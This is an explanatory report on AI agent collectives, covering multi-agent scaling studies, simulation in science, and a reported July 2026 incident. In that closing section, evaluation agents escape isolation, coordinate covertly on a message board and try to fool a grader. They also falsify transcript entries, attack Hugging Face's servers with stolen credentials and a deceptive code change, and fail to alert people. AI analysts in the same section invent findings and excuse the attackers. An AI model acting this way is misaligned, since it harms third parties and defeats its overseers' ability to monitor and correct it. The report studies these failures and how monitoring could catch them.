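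Other researchers looked for the best number of agents. In Li, Gu and colleagues' *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one to eight copies of a model took turns in a conversation. Adding agents did not improve the accuracy of small models. With larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall, and the best number of agents depended on the subject. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. In this test, the researchers padded shorter conversations with filler to make them all the same length, so longer text cannot explain the fall. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the gap between four agents and eight is only four answers out of 51.

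Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size. This part of their work did not measure the quality of the software, so it does not show that eight agents is the best number for the job.

### Two million agents and very few conversations

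All these experiments gave agents a task and made them exchange messages. MoltBook, the social media site for AI agents, does neither. Li and colleagues posted exam questions and much simpler requests there, and most of both went unanswered. In one test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such posts, 35 drew no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the count correctly.

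Li and colleagues also checked whether the comments on their exam questions contained useful hints. They removed any comment that gave an answer outright and showed the rest to nine models working alone. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse and one stayed the same. There were only 35 questions, and most of these changes amounted to one or two answers. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and fewer than 4% contained correct reasoning.

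*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) studied who talked to whom on the site, using 2.36 million posts from January to March. It found that 93.5% of posts drew no reply. A few very active agents dominated the discussions that did take place, and the other participants commented on those agents' posts without answering one another. Two thirds of the active accounts showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated network of fake accounts. Removing these accounts shrank the average discussion from about ten participants to between five and six.

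Lu and colleagues conclude that the agents' connections, rather than their capabilities, hold the site back. The claim about connections is plausible, because agents that never answer one another cannot combine what they know. The evidence that capabilities aren't the limit is weaker. The researchers put 22 models into small groups with a fixed pattern of who replied to whom, and found that how evenly the agents participated barely depended on the model. The fixed pattern made that result almost inevitable. The choice of model clearly did affect what the agents did in those groups. Under identical conditions, almost every agent running on GPT-5.4 adopted a proposed norm, while almost none running on GLM-5 did.

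### Searching in parallel

Claude Research, the parallel search system that Anthropic described in June 2025, is probably the best-known example of a team of agents doing much better than one. Its orchestrator splits a question among several subagents. According to Epoch AI, the team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Searching in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

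In one of Anthropic's examples, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A single agent searched for the companies one by one and failed, while a team of agents divided them up and succeeded. This task is close to ideal for a team, because the list of companies is known in advance and knowing one company's board doesn't help find another's.

The team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, so the 90.2% is not a collaboration gain in Fan and colleagues' sense. Anthropic made a similar point, reporting that the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on a hard test of web browsing. The 90.2% also comes from an internal test, which outsiders cannot repeat. The gain still matters in practice, because a single agent would struggle to use that many tokens in one long text. If only a team can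 make good use of them, it is no argument against the team that most of the gain comes from the extra tokens.

Such a system is worth its cost only when the answer is valuable. Search also suits multiple agents better than many tasks do, because the subagents only read and so cannot interfere with one another. Agents that edit the same program can undo one another's changes.

### Getting agents to cooperate

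Anthropic's engineers wrote detailed instructions for their system, including how many subagents to start for each kind of question. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that AI companies would soon replace such rules by training models to coordinate, much as better training had meant that models no longer needed to be told to think step by step.

Training may be necessary because more capable models are not reliably more cooperative. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and needed several pieces from the others to complete its tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always shared. Copies of OpenAI's o3-mini managed 50%, and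 copies of o3, a stronger model, managed 17%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, groups of o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum. When a program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them, the groups reached 15%. The agents could do the tasks but often failed to send what others had asked for. A small payment for sharing largely fixed this in the models that withheld information, while weaker models benefited more from explicit instructions. The study used one artificial game and eight models, so it cannot show how capable models behave in general. It does show that a team can score low for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

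In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model it had trained to lead a team of subagents. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Training changed only the lead model, called the orchestrator, while the subagents stayed fixed. Models tend to do everything themselves, one step at a time, so early in training Moonshot also rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents. It then phased out this reward so that the orchestrator would not start unnecessary subagents.

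The resulting "swarm" can have up to 100 subagents, and Moonshot reports that it finishes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. However, a single agent that cleared out old material whenever its memory filled up scored 74.9%. Most of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore come from limiting how much text each agent holds in memory, which a well-managed single agent can also do. A single agent cannot match the time the swarm saves.

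### An economy of agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), from a research group led from Harvard, describes a system without an orchestrator. Its agents hold virtual money and compete in auctions for the right to take the next step. Each agent has a fixed bid and a condition that determines when it can be useful. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions apply pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and then acts. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.

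Suppose a planner bids 2 and wins the first auction. It pays the 2 to the system, since no agent acted before it, and writes a plan. A calculating agent then bids 5, pays that to the planner, solves the problem and collects a reward of 10. The planner has made a profit of 3 and the calculating agent a profit of 5. If the plan had been useless, no later agent would have earned a reward, and agents that kept paying for such plans would eventually have gone bankrupt. So money flows back to agents whose early steps make later success possible, without anyone having to work out who deserved the credit.

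Every agent pays rent between tasks. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates variants of rich ones by rewriting their instructions. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals, so it is sure to get at least one chance.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on mathematics, financial research, scientific research, chip design and the cost of moving data between computers. On the financial questions, each agent had only one of four tools. The group's score rose from 45% to 60% after 30 practice tasks, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools and 50% for a debate. On the chip task, the group's designs scored 39.3 on a combined measure of energy and delay, where lower is better. A single agent with the same model scored 43.1.

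In mathematics, a group of Llama 3.1 8B agents improved from 15.9% to an average of 43.9% across runs, still below the 51.9% reported for the same model alone. The paper's headline figure of 57.0%, which is above the single model's score, comes from the best run. On the scientific results, the best run reached 20.0% and the average was 8.5%, both above the comparison system's 1.8%.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes groups of only 10 to 17 agents. John reports that performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auctions. This suggests that the rules contributed something beyond the number of agents. The researchers still plan to compare the groups with single models given the same computing budget, so nobody yet knows how much the agents gain by collaborating.

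A market can also save money. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes one in which small Gemini agents buy and sell pieces of work on questions about the news. The market closed 82% of the gap between one small agent and a larger, more accurate Gemini model, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. If the small agent scored 50% and the larger model 60%, for instance, the market would score about 58%. Most customers would probably accept the slightly lower score for that saving.

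### Which tasks gain, and why

Finding the board members of many companies suits a team because the parts need little from one another and together involve more text than one agent can handle well. Agents can also gain from trying the same problem many times, but only if something reliable picks out the right attempt. If each of N independent attempts has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

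1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts is right is more than 99.99%. A vote among the same attempts would almost certainly fail, because only about ten answers would be right and any more common wrong answer would get more votes. Tran and Kiela's imaginary judge would have had the same kind of advantage, on a small scale, when it chose between the team's answer and the single agent's.

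The low figures for effective team size describe groups that pool their answers, so they do not settle what a very large group could do. When a computer program has to pass a set of tests, or Lean can verify a formal proof, one success among thousands of failures is enough. There is no such check for a business plan or an interpretation of a historical document, so the group has to vote or trust one agent's judgement.

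Shared weaknesses limit a search too. If half the problems in a set need an idea that no copy of the model ever produces, then p is zero for those problems, and a million attempts will solve none of them. Extra attempts are most useful when they differ, so it helps to use other model families, assign different approaches or let agents report which approaches have already failed.

In programming, whether more agents help can depend a lot on the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents did slightly worse than single agents at fixing bugs, probably because finding a bug usually means following one trail of evidence. A large program has many parts that agents can build at the same time, and tests can show whether each part works, but the agents have to agree on how the parts fit together.

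Epoch AI believes that most economically valuable work can be divided into parts that need little shared information, though it says exactly how much is an open question. Kim and colleagues used six sets of tasks, and only financial analysis divided into such parts, but they did not choose the tasks to represent the economy.

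## 2025 and 2026: Simulation as a substitute for slow experiments

Agents can test a computer program in seconds, but someone usually has to make a drug or a new alloy and measure it, which may take weeks. A simulation may give an answer within an hour, so the faster the agents think, the more they gain from replacing experiments with simulations.

Simulation, broadly defined, is any calculation that predicts what a physical test would show. Some simulations solve equations, as traditional weather models do. Others are AI models trained on earlier measurements, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

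### What fast agents gain from simulation

The number of incubators and trained staff in a laboratory limits how many tests it can run at once, but a collective of 10,000 agents can run 10,000 simulated tests in parallel if its owner has enough chips. Agents can also repeat a simulated test exactly, change one condition at a time and try things that would be dangerous in a laboratory.

Simulation should also get cheaper. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a simulation that relies on an AI model will cost about a thousandth as much in five years, while cells will grow no faster than they do now. They also suggest that companies might spend much of their additional computing power on uses such as large-scale simulations, which would leave less for running agents.

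In the ten-year project, replacing half of the seven years of experiments with simulation would raise the limit from 1.43 to about 2.9 times as fast. If simulation replaces a share r of them and takes no time itself, the limit is

10 ÷ [7 × (1 − r)]

Finishing the project in one year would require simulation to replace six of the seven years of experiments. That is probably much more than twice as hard as replacing three, because researchers will start with the tests that are easiest to simulate.

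Some laboratory delays come from waiting for people to analyse data, though, and agents can shorten these without simulating anything. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a contract laboratory's check of a compound's identity and purity. The instruments need only a few minutes per run, but the report arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because chemists analyse samples one at a time and have other work in between. When Claude received the raw files, it finished the analysis in under 25 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

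Slow experiments also give people time to catch up. If a company's agents have to wait three weeks for a laboratory, its staff have three weeks to read what the agents have done so far. Without the wait, the staff would find it harder to keep pace, even if the agents thought no faster than before.

### Finding one good candidate in a thousand

The best use of a simulator is often to decide which physical tests are worth doing. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works. A simulator passes 80% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. If b is the share of candidates that are good, s the share of good ones that pass and f the share of bad ones that pass, then the share of good candidates among those that pass is

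(b × s) ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

About 7% of the candidates that pass are good (0.0008 ÷ 0.01079), so the laboratory needs about 14 tests for each success instead of 1,000. The table shows what happens to 100,000 candidates screened by this simulator and then by a second one that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes.

| Stage | Good candidates | Bad candidates | Share good | Physical tests per success |
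|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before simulation | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| After one simulator | 80 | 999 | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| After a second, independent simulator | 64 | 10 | 86% | 1.2 |

The second simulator is so useful only because its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If both had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes, all 999 bad candidates would pass again. Voting among copies of one model has the same weakness.

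Rejecting bad candidates matters more here than recognising good ones. If the simulator passed every good candidate, the laboratory would still need 11 tests per success. If the simulator passed 0.5% of the bad ones instead of 1%, the laboratory would need about seven. If it passed 10% of them, the laboratory would need 126.

The simulator also rejects 20 of the 100 good candidates. This hardly matters to a company that needs one working drug and has many to choose from, but it matters a lot when only one or two good answers exist, especially if they are unlike anything in the simulator's data, since it is more likely to misjudge those.

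### How a larger search exploits a simulator's errors

Most simulators give each candidate a score, and agents pick the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, or standard deviation. The table gives quality in standard deviations, with 0 as the average.

| Candidates | Score of the best-looking one | Its true quality | True quality of the best one with a perfect simulator |
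|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's true quality is on average only half its score, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. A larger search widens the gap between the winner's score and its true quality, from 1.8 with 100 candidates to 2.7 with 10,000. But it also finds a better candidate, so the extra agents are still worth having in this example. Searching 10,000 candidates with the flawed simulator gives a slightly better result than searching 100 with a perfect one.

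This reassuring result depends on the errors having the same bell-shaped distribution as true quality. Suppose instead one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the program and scores 10, whatever its merits. A search of 100 candidates has only about a 10% chance of including one of these, but a search of 10,000 will include about ten, and all of them will outscore the rest. The winner will then be no better than average, so the larger search does worse than the smaller one.

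Agents that adjust a design step by step to raise its score may find such faults even sooner than agents that pick from a random list. They can do this without intending to cheat, because they cannot tell a design that exploits a fault from an excellent one.

The obvious remedy is to test many of the leading candidates in the laboratory, chosen to differ from one another, and use the results to correct the simulator. Large collectives therefore still need physical tests, and this need grows as they search further beyond the simulator's training data.

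### Designing proteins

Researchers have probably taken this combination of simulation and testing furthest in protein design. The Virtual Lab, a small team of AI agents from Stanford University, tried to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would attach to recent variants of the virus that causes covid. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* as a collaboration between agents and people. According to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*, a principal investigator agent led the team and created three more agents with different scientific specialities, while a critic agent looked for mistakes. The agents discussed the plan in team meetings and worked on particular tasks alone, and a human researcher gave general feedback.

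The agents used existing programs to predict which proteins would work, rather than making the predictions themselves. They started with four known nanobodies, and ESM, a language model for proteins, rated possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer then predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta, an older program for modelling molecules, refined the result. The procedure combined these ratings into a weighted score, and the agents ended up with 92 designs.

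Stanford (2025) reported that the agents' work took only a few days. A laboratory then had to make the nanobodies and measure whether they attached to the virus. Two of the 92 designs looked promising. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that one gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the other to JN.1. Binding is only a first step, since a nanobody can attach to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

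Five agents were enough for this project, so it is better evidence for the value of dividing up work than for the value of using many agents. People could follow the work fairly well. John Pak, whose laboratory tested the designs, called the procedure "quite creative" but "very reasonable" in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*.

Anthropic ran a much larger design campaign in 2026. It asked Claude to design small proteins that bind to each of 15 target proteins, with 30 designs per target in each version of the test. In one version, Claude worked on all its targets at once for 48 hours. It could start any number of subagents and use up to 12,500 hours of computing on powerful chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running the whole time. Like the Virtual Lab, Claude used existing programs to design proteins and predict their shapes. It refined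 its designs on the computer over several rounds before choosing which to submit.

Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them bound to their targets. That is about 27%, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. For one model, 35% of designs bound when it worked on a single target at a time, compared with 27% when the targets shared a computing budget. Extra computing may explain some of the improvement, because the model could use up to 2,500 chip-hours per target when it worked on one at a time, compared with roughly 900 under the shared budget.

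Success rates for individual targets varied widely around these averages. For some targets, up to 90% of the designs worked. For maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface, the companies could not confirm that any of the 90 designs worked, although one gave a weak signal. All 90 had looked good enough in simulation for Claude to submit them, so someone relying on the simulations alone could not have told the easy targets from the hard ones.

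Anthropic says that designing proteins for one target used to take a specialist weeks or months, and that the laboratory work still takes weeks. Suppose a project used to need six weeks of design and three weeks of testing. Cutting the design to two days would shorten the project from 63 days to 23, making it about 2.7 times as fast, and testing would then take up nearly all of the time. A second round of designs based on the first results would need another three weeks of testing.

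In November, OpenAI tried to do without some of the specialised programs. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The project tested the models' abilities, not teamwork. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

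The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%. The comparison is loose because success rates depend heavily on the targets, as Anthropic's results show. Still, it is impressive that a general model reached the usual range for the field without a specialised program to draw the shapes.

A second set of tests had much higher success rates. When the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, 128 of 182 versions bound, and 179 of 272 altered fragments of medical antibodies still bound. These tasks were easier because the starting molecules already worked. In terms of the screening example, a much larger share of the candidates was good before any simulation was run.

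OpenAI also reported that its newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer-only benchmark, by 43.7% to 27.8%, but nobody had yet tested those designs in a laboratory. OpenAI had written in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer-only tests are "often of limited value", since a better score may not mean a more useful protein. The 11% is therefore the more informative figure.

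### Predicting experiments from the literature

Google's Co-Scientist is a looser substitute for experiments. Its agents read published research, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals, so their predictions come mostly from reasoning about other people's experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor agent that assigns work to six kinds of specialised agent, including ones that generate, review, rank, improve and compare hypotheses. The hypotheses compete in pairs and gain or lose points under the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players.

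Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as Co-Scientist did more work, with no sign of levelling off. But an AI system assigns these ratings, and a long tournament can select for persuasive mistakes just as a long search can select for a simulator's errors. When experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three single models on 11 goals, its average rank was 2.36. That was the best of the four, but only slightly better than 2.5, the average of ranks 1 to 4.

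In one test, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system to search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists looked at 30 of its top suggestions and picked five, three of which worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three from the system's list, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

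The tests of KIRA6 show that results can depend heavily on which cells are used. In the researchers' measurements, a concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell, far below the 180 needed for the non-leukaemia comparison cells. Two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose strong enough to halve their growth would already have harmed the comparison cells.

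Binimetinib, one of the first three successful drugs, worked very well against most of the leukaemia cells. But an earlier clinical trial had found that on its own it did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail patients who had already received many treatments, a group that sounds similar to the one in the trial. It reasoned that binimetinib should interact less with the antifungal drugs these patients often take. That may be correct, but it wouldn't help them if the drug doesn't treat their leukaemia.

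*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a small comparison between Co-Scientist and a scientist in choosing treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The researchers tested drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue that they grew from stem cells. Two of the three kinds of drug that Co-Scientist had proposed reduced scarring. One of the researchers had picked two other targets after reading the literature, and drugs against those did not reduce it.

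Two successes out of three is better than none out of two, but the sample is very small. If exactly two of the five choices were going to succeed and chance alone determined which, both would be among the system's three 30% of the time.

Growing the tissue was slow, and faster agents could not have sped it up. The researchers put the cells into small wells on day 10, added the drugs on day 13 and followed some of the organoids until day 31. They added the drugs together with the substance that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent new scars, not whether they treat existing ones, which most patients have. An organoid is itself a kind of simulation, made of living cells, and its results may not carry over to a whole liver.

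The fastest result came from microbiology. Some pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes are found in many species of bacteria, and researchers had discovered how they spread but had not yet published the answer. Co-Scientist took two days to reach the same explanation: the DNA travels in particles that can use the tails of many different viruses to get into bacteria. The two days are a fair measure of how quickly the system can produce a good hypothesis, but they do not include the experiments that showed it was right, which the researchers had already done.

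### Forecasts that the weather checks every day

Hurricane forecasting shows what simulation can do when physical feedback is frequent and readily available. Google DeepMind's forecasting model is a single specialised program, not a collective of agents. It learned from past weather how the atmosphere and storms tend to develop, whereas traditional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics.

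Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind научился предсказывать опасные ураганы на сутки раньше* that Google DeepMind's hurricane model can produce up to 1,000 scenarios of how a storm might develop. Forecasters use the spread of the scenarios to judge how certain to be. Because they don't pick the scenario they like best, as a drug designer picks the highest-scoring candidate, running more scenarios does not favour the model's errors the way a larger search does. But it does not remove a mistake that all the scenarios share.

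Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model can give an extra day of warning. In an independent assessment, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that by early September the model had predicted the paths of the year's storms better than any other publicly available model, in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It had also beaten the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, which can draw on all the models.

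In early October 2026, most conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western end of Florida, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm proves little, but forecasters can use results from many. They can check a five-day forecast after five days, and a single storm can provide dozens of forecasts. The Hurricane Center first used the model in its official forecasts in 2025, and by the end of that season it was among the best models.

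Nobody can trace a forecast through such a model and explain each step in terms of physics, but people can judge from its record how far to trust it. This check works because the next storm usually resembles earlier ones. The record is a weaker guide to a storm unlike any the model has learned from.

### Equations, data and the human body

Simulators are most reliable where people know the equations and can solve them accurately enough. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, and chip designers test a circuit on a computer before manufacturing it. In fields like these, a large collective can search through many designs with little risk of being misled, as long as the designs stay within the conditions the equations cover.

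Plentiful data can make up for equations that are missing or too hard to solve. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and weather models can draw on decades of daily measurements. Protein designers can therefore predict shapes quite well, but they have much less data on how strongly two proteins bind, which may be one reason most designs still fail.

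Whole-body medicine has neither. Gottweis and colleagues list several reasons why a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not help a patient. Too little of it may reach the tumour, the body may break it down too quickly, it may act on something else, or the tissue around the cancer may make it resistant. Patients also differ. If a simulator predicted each of five such factors correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all five right only about a third of the time.

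The published data are also skewed toward successes, because researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. Gottweis and colleagues name this as a limitation of Co-Scientist. A system that reads mostly about successes will tend to expect too many of them. Adding agents that read the same literature would not correct this, but a company could help by giving the agents its own records of failures.

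Even a crude simulator of the human body would be worth having. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Suppose a simulator passed 80% of the drugs that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail. Out of 100 drugs, it would pass 8 good ones and 27 bad ones, so companies would need about 4.4 trials per success instead of 10. They would lose two of the ten good drugs but avoid 63 failed trials.

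It is hard to find out whether the simulator is that good. To measure the 30% to within about five percentage points, its developers would need to try it on more than 300 drugs that had failed. They could use old trials, but the results may have been in an AI model's training data, so the model could be repeating them rather than predicting them. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in its protein campaign by including two targets from very recent competitions, whose laboratory results came back within weeks. New trials of 300 drugs would take years, and by then the developers would probably have replaced the simulator with a newer one whose error rates nobody had measured.

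## July to December 2026: Following what large agent groups do

An accident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to follow a large group of fast agents. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers.

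Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a large group of AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on their main message board in about five days. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

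Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board.

### How knowledge and roles spread

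The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In the first hour, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had obtained their flags, so they could then have submitted them and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this nonexistent grader, so the board had spread a mistaken belief as effectively as a useful discovery.

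Roles also spread between agents. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over as the main coordinator. The new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

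The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but that the others could learn from. Some agents hesitated, then agreed because they thought their chances were already poor. No person had designed these roles. However, OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain why they adopted roles so readily.

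Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a very long-running agent of the same ability could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn how the grading works and then use that knowledge, but in a group one member can submit early and leave behind a program that reports to the rest. However, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for during the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

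Some habits spread by copying and others arose more than once. On the evening of 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long. Eight hours after that, an agent noticed a third mailbox and copied the idea within seven minutes. The agents also began to use words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared work. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when none objected.

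On 11 July one agent found a serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and a second confirmed it and told the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most hoped to learn something about the grader they had imagined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

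### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The agents had been leaving one another notes since May. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

| 2026 | What the agents were doing | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanging notes and reaching the internet | One team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Controlling a shared internal service | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
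| 4 to 7 July | Overloading the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt the service, which cleared the board, and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Building a new board and attacking Hugging Face | They had not noticed the attack |
| 16 and 17 July | Trying to get into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had lost any data |
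| 19 to 21 July | Gaining control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert led staff to the agents, and they made the connection with Hugging Face a day later and announced it the day after that |

OpenAI staff had seen a message board six weeks before the attack, which was plenty of time to act, so speed does not explain the failures of May and June. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the outage in early July.

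Speed mattered much more in July. Less than three days after the first message on the new board, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. The attack then weakened largely because many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

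OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But detecting this incident is a weaker test than detecting something unfamiliar, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the evaluation continued even though the alarm had worked.

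### Reconstructing what happened

The investigators had far more evidence than they could read. They received about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading four words a second for 2,000 hours a year would need 68 years to read them all. Hugging Face faced a smaller version of the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that it counted 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which led nowhere. The company warned that AI attackers can try more routes and also increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

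It was also difficult to tell whether the evidence was complete. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues tested this selection by looking for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only 3 of the 15. OpenAI searched more closely and found 6, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

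OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. In a new test of 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified a probable author for 6 more. Other investigators could use this simple test whenever they have separate records of what agents said to one another and what each agent did.

The fuller set revealed that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the false entries that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people. But a successful forgery would be hard to detect from the forged record alone, so investigators need at least one copy of the record that the agents cannot access.

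Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they relied on AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed many subagents. The analysts used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages. These pages were themselves hard to follow and often left out what mattered most. One analyst overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

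The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that reported this did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

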